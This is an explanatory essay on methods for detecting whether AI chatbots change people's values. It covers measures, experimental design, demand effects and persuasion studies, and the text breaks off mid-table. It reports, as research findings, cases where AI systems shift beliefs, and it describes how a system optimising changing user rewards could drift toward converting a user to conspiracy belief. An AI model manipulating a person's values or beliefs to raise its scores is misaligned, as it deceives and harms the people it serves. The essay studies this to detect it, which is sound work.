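# Self-Report and Behavior as Evidence That an AI Has Changed People's Values

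## What has to be measured, and why it is difficult

Talking with an AI system can change what a person thinks about a topic, and may also change what they care about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) called for a research field devoted to this possibility. In most experiments since then, people interact with a chatbot, and researchers afterwards either ask them questions or record something they do. Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses, and they sometimes disagree. The problem is most awkward when the AI is meant to serve the same values that may have changed.

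Suppose the five board members of a food cooperative share an AI assistant. The assistant drafts the purchasing plan by balancing the goals each member has entered, so all five are its principals, the people whose values it should serve. One of them, Ruth, joined the board because of animal welfare and ranked it first. She talks with the assistant most days about suppliers and budgets. After seven months she enters her priorities again, with low prices first and animal welfare fourth, and the next plan contains more cheap meat. Ruth tells the others she has thought it over. They want to know whether the assistant caused the change.

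They have a stake in the answer because a shift in Ruth's ranking changes what everyone gets. The answer also matters for judging whether the assistant is doing its job. Ruth is easier to please if she cares mainly about price than if she wants meat from well-kept animals. If the board judges the assistant by how satisfied members are with each plan, her ratings would go up even though the plans have become worse by the standard she held seven months earlier.

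*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case numerically. A system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores the exposure at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 every time after, so over three or more steps the best-scoring policy is to convert him, even if no designer intended it. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences removes that incentive but causes what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob had started out as a believer, he would get conspiracy theories indefinitely, and Ruth could never change her mind.

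So a finding that the assistant changed Ruth's values would not by itself show that it wronged her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and the board cannot classify Ruth's case until it knows what changed and why. It also cannot rely on Ruth's approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the chatbot Claude and flagged those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, the flagged ones received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

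### What might have changed

A value is how much a person cares about an outcome for its own sake, such as Ruth's concern that animals not suffer. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, names two features that matter for measurement: values apply across situations, and people rank them by relative importance. So if Ruth comes to care more about prices, her ranking could change even though she cares about animals as much as before.

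A belief is about how the world is, for instance that hens at a certain farm live in crowded cages. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something specific, such as a proposal to stop stocking meat. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2005) note in *Attitudes* that at least some beliefs can be checked against external evidence, while attitudes mostly cannot. *Health Behavior and Health Education* uses the psychologist Icek Ajzen's definition of an intention as a person's readiness to perform a given behavior. Someone who says "I will eat less meat next month" is stating an intention, and the behavior is what that person then buys and eats.

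Any of these can change without the others. If the assistant persuades Ruth that the hens live well, her attitude to the farm may improve and her purchases may change as a result, while her concern for animals stays the same (psychologists' expectancy-value model formalizes this separation). Concern for animals can also coexist with eating them. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, describe this "meat paradox": in several developed countries, most people have ethical concerns about factory farming, yet nearly everyone eats animal products. In three randomized experiments, they tested a 20-minute film that argues for plant-based eating. The film substantially raised viewers' intentions to cut back but did not reduce the amount of meat and animal products they reported eating about two weeks later.

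The term a study uses is a poor guide to which of the five the researchers measured. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Those ratings are evaluations of specific acts, so they are attitudes rather than values. A chatbot could shift them by changing what people believe about the harm done.

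Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values themselves. They had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas and then rate how much they resembled the people in a series of short portraits, each of whom cares about a particular thing. Before writing on the second dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. These participants' priorities shifted toward personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones, but the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. Rahman and colleagues therefore distinguish the priorities active during one judgment from the underlying hierarchy, which changes over years. Ruth's fellow board members are asking about the hierarchy. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a taxonomy of the effects of long chatbot use, lists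 "value and goal drift" among the effects that a single session cannot reveal.

### Answers and acts

Researchers cannot observe a value directly, so they infer it from what people say or do. A self-report measure records what a person tells the researcher, and a behavioral measure records what the person did.

Stated intentions and accounts of past conduct are both self-reports. If a person says "I voted in May," that is a self-report, while an entry in the public voting record counts as behavior. The food questionnaire that Mathur and colleagues used is also a self-report, even though it asks how often a person ate chicken or pork in the past week. In validation studies, such questionnaires correlated at about 0.50 with 24-hour recalls for meat and eggs, and the recalls are also self-reports.

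The difference between self-report and behavior can be small. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) first asked participants whether they wanted to sign a real petition, and a "yes" was a self-report. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click to sign. That final click was behavior, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step as signers.

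When people use AI assistants, a researcher also has to check that a person performed an act before counting it as evidence about them. If Ruth's assistant places her grocery order, the receipt records what the assistant did. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest and, short of time, has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment may misstate the person's position even though their beliefs and values are intact.

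The choice of measure can determine what a study finds. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) looked back at the ten largest effects in an earlier review of attempts to reduce meat eating. Nine came from studies that had measured attitudes or intentions.

### Why before and after is not enough

Other events in the seven months between Ruth's two rankings could explain why they differ. Food prices may have risen, or she may have lost income. The board is also asking about Ruth because her answers changed the most, and in any group that answers the same questions twice, someone's answers will change the most. If her first ranking was a little more extreme than her usual view, her second would tend to be closer to that view even if nothing had influenced her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

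Experimenters face the same problem. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, includes a group who talk with the AI about an irrelevant topic, to rule out regression to the mean. It also varies the order of the questions, in case people rate a belief differently right after explaining it.

The experiment by Teng and colleagues shows why an unchanged average in a control condition does not by itself rule out regression to the mean. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness when it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 in the first case and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 in the second, which had 26 participants. Regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions. The average did not change for scenarios that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot,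 but it was near the middle of the scale, so it could stay the same even if high and low ratings moved toward each other. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

Random assignment handles these rival explanations together. If a coin flip decides who talks with the AI, then rising prices, private troubles and regression to the mean affect both groups equally on average. The average difference in outcome between the groups is the treatment effect. A first measurement is then optional. Mathur and colleagues skipped it, because randomization already balances the groups on average and early questions about meat might have given away the study's purpose. Where a first measurement exists, researchers can subtract one change from the other:

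effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Rahman and colleagues calculated their effects this way. The comparison group's priorities also moved between the first and second tasks, in a different direction from those of the people who talked with a chatbot and about a third as far. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included that drift in the estimated effect of the conversation.

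The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group did. In that study the comparison group read a fixed text written by AI, so the result describes what a live conversation adds to reading, though some of the difference may be due to the conversation taking several minutes longer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 981 people talk with an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days, about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Preferences about whom to confide in shifted away from humans and toward AI only when the conversations turned personal. If everyone had talked about personal matters, the study could not have separated the effect of the topic from the effect of daily contact with an AI.

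Even a perfect experiment would leave the board with some doubt about Ruth. A treatment effect is an average over many people, and nobody can observe the Ruth who went seven months without the assistant. An experiment can make it more or less likely that the assistant changed her values. Most existing experiments also last much less than seven months. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that the field mostly studies short-term attitude change, using randomized trials with surveys before and after a conversation. They think this design can show causes but is too narrow to use alone.

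### Reading the size of an effect

Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. Green and colleagues use this version where the data allow:

Δ = (treated mean − comparison mean) / SD of the comparison group before treatment

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, talking with ChatGPT moved the personal-versus-social score by 0.429 points more than reading did. The standard deviation (SD) across all participants at the start was 0.837, so the difference was 0.51 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average person to roughly the 70th percentile of the comparison group. Green and colleagues pooled 41 studies that tried to reduce consumption of meat and animal products and found an effect of 0.07 SD, which moves the average person to about the 53rd percentile. Appeals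 to animal welfare had an effect of 0.03 SD. The same change in points equals more SDs in a like-minded group than in a divided one, because scores in a like-minded group vary less.

Changes in outcomes that either happen or don't are usually measured in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points in one of their studies, which means about 20 more signers per hundred people. A rise from 10 to 15 percent is an increase of five percentage points, but it is also a 50 percent increase, and headline writers tend to use the larger number.

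Points on a 0–100 attitude scale look like percentage points but don't measure the share of people who changed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses such a scale in an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them. An average shift of ten points could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, and possibly nobody changed sides. Effects on answers in standard deviations therefore can't be ranked by size against effects on actions in percentage points. A small change in attitude can lead someone to sign a petition if they were already close to signing, while someone far from signing can become much more favorable and still not sign.

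### How each kind of measure can mislead

Random assignment can show that an AI changed what people report or do, but not whether it did so by changing their values. Self-report and behavioral measures can each mislead on this point, in different ways.

| Measure | What can move it while values stay the same | What can hide a real change in values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Demand effects, expressive responding, strategic misreporting, a changed reading of the question | The same influences, when they favor the old answer |
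| Behavioral | New facts, pressure, opportunity, habit | Habit, cost, lack of opportunity |

A demand effect arises when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to fit. Expressive responding means giving an answer one does not believe, usually to show political loyalty. Members of the cooperative's board might also misreport strategically. The assistant turns their stated priorities into purchases, so a member who wants cheaper food has a reason to overstate how much price matters. After months of talk about farming standards, Ruth may understand the words "animal welfare" differently.

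Changes in how people use a rating scale can be hard to spot. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, a standard way of isolating relative priorities. Concern for others then appeared to fall among people who had talked with a chatbot, although their raw ratings of it had changed little. They had rated the portraits as a whole somewhat higher, which raised the average that was subtracted.

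Circumstances can change what people do just as readily. Green and colleagues reviewed trials in which a cafeteria listed its vegetarian option at eye level on the menu board and a restaurant put up signs saying that more and more customers were choosing vegetarian dishes. If people order differently after such changes, that doesn't show that they care more about animals. A single act can also mislead, because someone who eats one vegetarian meal may make up for it by eating more meat later.

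Values can also change while behavior stays the same. Ruth might stop caring how hens live but still buy the same free-range eggs every week because they are in her standing order or the shop stocks no others. Her receipts would not show the change in her values until the price went up or the shop began stocking a cheaper box.

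## Separating changed values from changed beliefs

Whether Ruth approves of a cheaper brand of eggs depends on what she values and on what she thinks will happen if she buys it, such as a lower bill or more crowded hens. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure this kind of approval. Participants rate a policy, a candidate or an act before and after talking with a chatbot, and researchers report how far the ratings moved. The ratings may have moved because participants' values changed, because their beliefs changed, or both, and the ratings alone do not show which.

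### How an attitude combines values and beliefs

The expectancy-value model, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed, treats an attitude as a sum over the outcomes a person has in mind:

attitude = Σ (value of the outcome × believed effect on it)

Suppose a voter gives jobs a value of 2 and lower emissions a value of 1. She believes a climate policy will eliminate some jobs (−0.5) and cut emissions considerably (+0.8). Her attitude toward the policy is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.8 = −0.2, so she is mildly opposed.

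Now an AI shows her evidence that the policy will cost very few jobs, and her first belief moves to −0.1. Her attitude becomes 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.8 = +0.6. She supports the policy, though she cares about jobs as much as before. If instead her beliefs stay the same but she comes to care less about jobs, so that her values are 1 and 1, her attitude becomes 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.8 = +0.3. A survey would show a switch from opposition to support in both cases, with a larger change in the first, where her values stayed the same.

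If values and beliefs both change, there is no unique way to divide the persuasion between them, even for a researcher who knows all the numbers. With values of 1 and 1 and the new belief about jobs, her attitude is +0.7, which is 0.9 above where it started. The change of values alone would have raised it by 0.5 and the change of belief alone by 0.8, for a total of 1.3. That total is more than 0.9 because good news about jobs has less effect on someone who cares less about them.

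Theorists differ in how far their models allow for changes in values. Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares a model in which only new information changes preferences, one in which prior beliefs can change too, and one in which fundamental desires can also change. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, says that most models of rational action assume preferences change only when beliefs do. It argues that preferences can also change when someone becomes aware of a possibility they had not foreseen. For example, an AI might tell the voter that the policy would mean cleaner air around schools. If she had always cared about children's health but never connected it with the policy, the sum gains a term and her attitude toward the policy improves, although her values have not changed.

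The values assigned to outcomes in the sum can also depend on beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire or build a shelter. The voter may likewise value jobs because she thinks unemployment ruins families. If so, learning that the unemployed receive generous support could lower her "value" for jobs from 2 to 1, even though she cares about families as much as ever. To measure values, a researcher has to ask about outcomes that people care about for their own sake.

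### What AI conversations mostly change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how AI persuades. The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 0–100 scale, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

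Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the persuasion strategy in the model's instructions. When they told it to supply facts and evidence, ratings moved 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects. The number of claims was not itself randomized, so conditions with more claims may have differed in other ways, but the randomized instructions also support the conclusion that supplying facts and evidence increases persuasion.

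Information is therefore the main known driver of attitude change in these conversations, and in the expectancy-value model new facts act most directly on beliefs. If an AI moves voters ten points on an immigration policy, the most likely explanation is that they now expect different things from the policy. Some of the effect remained a month later, but changed beliefs can last too. The experiments don't rule out a change in values, since facts can alter what people care about. Ruth may have started caring about hens when she learned how they live. Moral reframing worked poorly, but this isn't evidence that values resist persuasion, because the technique tries to connect the policy to values a person already has. The finding about information also may not extend beyond attitudes, since in the petition experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instruction to use information did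 not produce larger effects on what people did.

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure beliefs more directly. In *Just the Facts*, belief in a theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the AI argued with evidence. When the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it told many more stories and appealed more to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

False evidence can change beliefs about as much as true evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Standard GPT-4o produced similar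 effects in both directions. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which an AI told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief rose when participants heard the supposed evidence and fell when it was rebutted, as one would expect if the first conversation had changed their picture of the world but not their values.

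An attitude can change along with a belief about the facts. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes fact-based conversations that weakened belief in those theories and also made participants more favorable toward Jews. Someone who stops believing that a group is plotting against them has one less reason to dislike it, so their attitude can become warmer without a change in values.

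Other conversations rely less on facts, and their results are harder to interpret. In Costello, Pennycook and colleagues' *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, 1,108 Americans talked with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation encouraged them to take an immigrant's perspective. Prejudice was 0.12 SD lower after that conversation. Participants may have come to care more about immigrants, or they may have formed a more accurate idea of immigrants' lives.

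### Tests that hold beliefs fixed

A test of values should distinguish the voter who learned something about jobs from the voter who came to care less about them. Several designs can do this, though none is foolproof.

A researcher can ask people to choose between outcomes they are told are certain. Suppose the voter can have either one unit of extra jobs or 1.5 units of emission cuts. With her original values, she picks the jobs, which are worth 2 to her against 1.5 for the cuts, and new facts about the policy don't change her choice. If her values have changed so that a unit of each is worth 1 to her, she picks the cuts. The board could likewise ask Ruth to choose between two farms after telling her exactly how the hens live and what the eggs cost. She might doubt some of what she is told or suspect the cheaper farm of cutting corners elsewhere, so the board should also ask what she assumed.

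Conjoint experiments extend this to many features. Participants choose repeatedly between pairs of options, such as boxes of eggs that differ in price, space per hen and distance from the farm. The researcher varies the features at random and estimates how much weight each one carries, and so how much of one feature people will give up for another. Before her values change, the voter needs two units of emission cuts to make up for the loss of one unit of jobs. Afterward she needs only one. Trade-offs against money are harder to interpret. If Ruth used to pay a dollar extra for eggs from hens with an outdoor run and now pays only 40 cents extra, she may care less about hens, or she may have less money.

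Researchers can also ask people separately about their beliefs, such as how many jobs they think the policy will eliminate and how much they think it will reduce emissions. If their attitude toward the policy has changed but these beliefs have not, a change in values becomes more plausible. But people answer such questions imprecisely, and researchers may fail to ask about an outcome that matters. Either way, researchers miss part of the effect of beliefs and can easily mistake it for an effect of values.

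Another option is to give everyone the same facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an experiment with 336 participants, chatbots gave the same accurate facts about US defense spending but framed them in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. A single conversation shifted attitudes, but it tended to backfire when the frame conflicted with the participant's values. Because the facts were the same, they cannot easily explain a difference between the frames' effects. However, the frames may have drawn attention to different consequences of defense spending, which would change attitudes without changing values.

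Because values apply across situations, a changed value should also affect cases that the AI never discussed. Suppose the voter believes that a second policy will reduce jobs by 0.4 units and emissions by 0.6. Her attitude to it is −0.2 with her original values, whatever she has learned about the first policy, and +0.2 with the new ones. But beliefs can also spread to new cases. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in exploratory analyses that arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in theories that had not come up, and that arguing against one lowered it. Someone who concludes that officials lie can apply that conclusion widely. The best new case therefore involves the same value but different facts. If the assistant has talked with Ruth only about farms, the board could ask her about soap tested on animals.

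When the AI has made false claims, researchers can correct them and measure again. If the claim about jobs was false and the voter accepts the correction, her attitude returns to −0.2 if the claim had changed her beliefs, but stays at +0.3 if her values changed instead. This test needs a comparison group because a correction can do more than cancel the false claims. In the conspiracy experiments, belief ended up lower after the correction than it had started. Giving the same correction to people who never had the first conversation would show its effect on its own.

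| | Before | After new facts about jobs | After a change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the policy | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Preferred certain outcome | Jobs | Jobs | Emission cuts |
| Emission cuts needed to make up for one unit of jobs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitude to the second policy | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Attitude to the first policy after a correction about jobs | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

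### Value inventories

A value inventory covers broad aims instead of particular policies. Rahman and colleagues took their portraits from the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which builds on Schwartz's theory and has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, so researchers can see whether a person's priorities have shifted in a particular direction.

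Such questionnaires can register change. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which exercises designed to shift values moved people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts, and one 30-minute exercise still had an effect four weeks later. In their own study, they divided the 57 portraits into three sets so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. Average scores on some groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between sets. For comparison, the chatbots' effects on the personal-versus-social score were 0.31 to 0.43 points. Rahman and colleagues could deal with this by rotating the sets among participants and adjusting for the remaining differences. With a single person like Ruth, a difference between questionnaires could be mistaken for a change in values.

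Rahman and colleagues warn that a value profile collected just after a conversation with an AI may partly reflect what the conversation made prominent. They suggest measuring values before the conversation, independently of the AI, or again later. The cooperative's assistant does none of these if it asks Ruth for her priorities at the end of a long talk about budgets.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One part asks people how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered, are to their judgments of right and wrong. People may not know how relevant these considerations are to their own judgments. The other part asks whether they agree with moral statements. Some of these are about specific matters, such as rich children inheriting money, so the answers partly reflect attitudes toward those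 matters.

A study can use the questionnaire without measuring whether values changed. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues gave it to Americans before the experiment, and GPT-4o used their answers to choose moral arguments for transgender rights. Compared with people who had no conversation, participants became more supportive by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, though the effects had weakened substantially a week later. The researchers used moral foundations to tailor the arguments and measured attitudes as the outcome, so these results could have occurred even if no participant's foundations had changed.

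Inventories also miss narrow values. Schwartz's portraits include people who care about nature, but none who cares about farm animals in particular, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has only one statement about hurting a defenseless animal. Ruth could stop caring how hens live and still get almost the same scores.

### The two-week change in moral judgments

Reports in 2026 that one chatbot conversation can change people's moral judgments for two weeks are based on an experiment by Teng and colleagues. They recruited participants at the University of Hong Kong, and each participant completed eight rounds. In each round, the participant rated a one-sentence case for immorality and for how much punishment the person deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the case again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the immorality rating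 without revealing this aim. In the other four, it discussed something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated the same eight cases again.

The shifts in immorality ratings seen right after the conversations persisted at the follow-up. Over the two weeks, ratings went from 6.98 to 6.81 for cases on which the chatbot had argued for leniency, and from 4.44 to 4.67 for cases on which it had argued for strictness. In the neutral rounds, the average rating was 5.58 before the conversation, 5.55 after it and 5.38 at the follow-up. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

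Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even grew, but their supplementary analysis gives a reason for caution. In the neutral rounds, ratings of cases that participants had first rated above five fell between the session and the follow-up, while ratings of the leniency cases stayed roughly level. The researchers attribute the fall to regression to the mean and see the steady ratings as lasting persuasion. But the fall also narrowed the difference between the two conditions over the two weeks. The neutral chatbot never discussed the case, so the comparison also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the case for five minutes.

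The chatbot's instructions suggest that it may have changed participants' beliefs about the facts of each case. To make people stricter, it was told to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and alternatives the person in the case had ignored. To make them more lenient, it was told to bring up motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. These are mostly matters of fact, and the cases left many facts open. One case describes only a judge who takes on a criminal trial although he is friends with the defendant. Participants had to imagine whether he had told anyone and whether another judge was available, and five minutes of discussion could easily change what they imagined.

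Many of the same people became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, depending on their first ratings. If they had come to care more about fairness in general, their judgments of different unfair acts should have tended to move in the same direction. The change also barely extended to punishment, where the chatbot's overall effect had disappeared by the follow-up. The study had no value inventory, separate questions about beliefs or new cases, so it cannot show that anything changed beyond judgments of these eight cases.

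### What would count as a change in values

How convincing these tests are depends partly on what one thinks a value is. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether people's preferences are anything more than their choices, which is a closely related question.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their choices, without assuming anything about their feelings. If someone buys A when they could have afforded B, they reveal a preference for A, and a consistent person will not buy B on another occasion when A is also affordable. On a strict reading, "preference" means only this pattern of choices. This view is attractive because other people can observe choices, and choosing one thing means giving up another, whereas anyone can say that they put animals first. A preference that never affected any choice would also explain nothing. A defender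 of this view would look for evidence of a changed preference in a reversal between the same options at the same prices and income, such as Ruth picking the cheap eggs when she used to pick the free-range ones. Her new ranking also counts, but as a choice, because the assistant uses it to buy food.

Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people's choices do not necessarily reveal their preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both stay loyal because they follow a moral rule, they act as if they had different preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a similar point about beliefs with the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice does not show that he prefers death to a life with her.

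The voter's switch is a less dramatic example, since many combinations of values and beliefs would produce it. Sen and Hausman would want to know what Ruth thinks she is choosing between, what rules she follows and what reasons she gives. They could also object that if she has changed her mind about how the hens live, the two boxes of eggs are not the same options as before. Telling people exactly what the outcomes are answers part of that objection, if they believe what they are told.

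The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a different problem in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average. Many people chose the safer one when asked which they would rather play, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. The odds were stated, so a change in beliefs about them cannot explain the reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often work out a preference only when someone asks, and that the form of the question affects what they attend to. A question about price, for example, draws attention to the amounts of money. People can still have stable values on this account. But if Ruth cannot tell how much extra to pay for eggs just from caring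 about both hens and prices, she has to work out an answer, and a conversation she has just had may influence how she does it. The short-lived shift that Rahman and colleagues measured fits this account well.

On this view, a change in values should be accepted only if it appears across different kinds of questions and on days when the person has not just been talking with the AI. The board could ask Ruth to rank her priorities, choose between two farms and say how much more she would pay for eggs from the farm with better animal welfare. If she gives animal welfare less weight than before in all three answers, she probably does care less about it. If she ranks it lower only when the assistant asks, the board should first suspect that the assistant's way of asking caused the drop.

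## Checking survey answers for demand effects

If the other board members ask Ruth to rank her priorities again, she will know why and can guess which answer they would like. Participants in experiments also know that someone is studying them, and they can often work out what the researcher hopes to find.

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term "demand characteristics" for the features of an experiment that reveal its hypothesis. It opens with a 1908 observation about subjects' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". *This Week's Citation Classic* (Orne, 1979) later summed up the argument that participants do more than react to stimuli, and that how they see the whole situation can strongly affect what they do.

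A demand effect occurs only if participants guess at the hypothesis, care enough to help or resist the researcher, and know which answer would do that. If they guess wrong, their answers may shift in a direction the researcher didn't anticipate. Participants can show a demand effect without lying. Someone who believes a conversation was supposed to change their values may search their feelings for signs that it did, and find some.

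### Why persuasion experiments are at risk

Participants in AI persuasion experiments can easily guess what the researcher is looking for. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how far the US should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from ending all support to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win. Participants then had six minutes to chat about it with GPT-4o, which in the treatment group argued for the midpoint, keeping support at its current level. Afterwards they described their favorite holiday, as a distraction, and answered the Ukraine question again. The treatment group moved 0.39 points (about 0.42 SD) closer to the midpoint than the comparison group did. But people who argue with a chatbot about Ukraine and then see the same question again can tell that the researcher is looking for a change.

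Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the treatment itself can produce the guess. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break the measured effect into parts:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the comparison group

If the two demand effects are equal, they cancel. De Quidt and colleagues use the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another, to show what happens when the effects differ. A man might naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. If he reads in the instructions that the recipient knows, he infers that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. If he reads that the recipient does not know, he infers that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The measured effect is $5, all of it due to demand.

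The comparison group in Walter's experiment also talked about Ukraine, but with a chatbot instructed to make people feel validated and keep them from changing their minds. This design usefully holds the topic and the amount of thinking constant. But the two chatbots gave opposite hints about what the researchers wanted, so any demand effects could have widened the difference between the groups instead of canceling out.

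### Creating demand on purpose

Researchers cannot see how much participants are trying to please them. De Quidt and colleagues therefore encourage some participants to give higher answers and others to give lower ones, and measure how much the answers change.

In the weak instructions, the researchers state an expectation. Some participants in an investment task read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would, and others read the same sentence with "less". The phrase "who are shown these instructions" makes both versions true, because the researchers do expect people who read "more" to invest more and people who read "less" to invest less. In the strong instructions, the researchers make a request. For example, some participants in the dictator game read "You will do us a favor if you give more" than normal, and others read the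 same sentence with "less".

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that on average people do not defy the instructions:

answer when pushed down ≤ answer with no instruction ≤ answer when pushed up

The other is that the pushes are strong enough to enclose the answer people would give if they had no thought of pleasing anyone:

answer when pushed down ≤ natural answer ≤ answer when pushed up

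Researchers can test monotonicity because they can observe all three averages it involves. They cannot observe the natural answer, so they have to argue for the enclosing assumption. If both assumptions hold, demand can have distorted the ordinary answers by at most the distance between the two pushed averages.

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, covering 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. The tasks included giving money away, returning entrusted money, choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, taking risks, reporting honestly when a lie would pay, and pressing keys for ten minutes. With the weak instructions, which only mentioned the researcher's expectation, groups pushed in opposite directions differed by an average of 0.13 SD. The difference ranged from almost nothing for unpaid key-pressing to 0.29 SD for returning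 entrusted money, and in most tasks it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the strong instructions, which asked participants for a favor, the difference averaged 0.6 SD and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

In a test for defiance, people played the dictator game or made an investment twice, the second time with a strong instruction. About 65 percent changed their choice in the instructed direction, 30 percent did not change it, and 5 percent changed it in the opposite direction. Defiance may be more common after a political argument, because some people resent the attempt to change their minds. Too much defiance would invalidate the bounds.

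### Bounds on a treatment effect

To find the smallest effect consistent with the data, the researcher compares treated participants who were pushed down with comparison participants who were pushed up. The largest possible effect comes from the opposite comparison:

lower bound = treated mean when pushed down − comparison mean when pushed up

upper bound = treated mean when pushed up − comparison mean when pushed down

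De Quidt and colleagues tried this on the key-pressing task, where the treatment paid people one cent per 100 points. The weak instructions gave a range of 0.67 to 0.75 SD for the effect of pay on effort, and the strong ones gave a range of 0.23 to 1.21 SD. Both ranges exclude zero, so a wish to please the researcher cannot explain why paid people worked harder. They also estimated that being certain the researcher wanted high effort raised effort about as much as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points.

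Now suppose that an AI conversation raises support for a policy by 0.36 SD, and that the distance between the pushed averages is 0.13 SD in each group, with the ordinary answers in the middle. Setting the comparison group's ordinary average to zero gives these means:

| | Pushed down | No instruction | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
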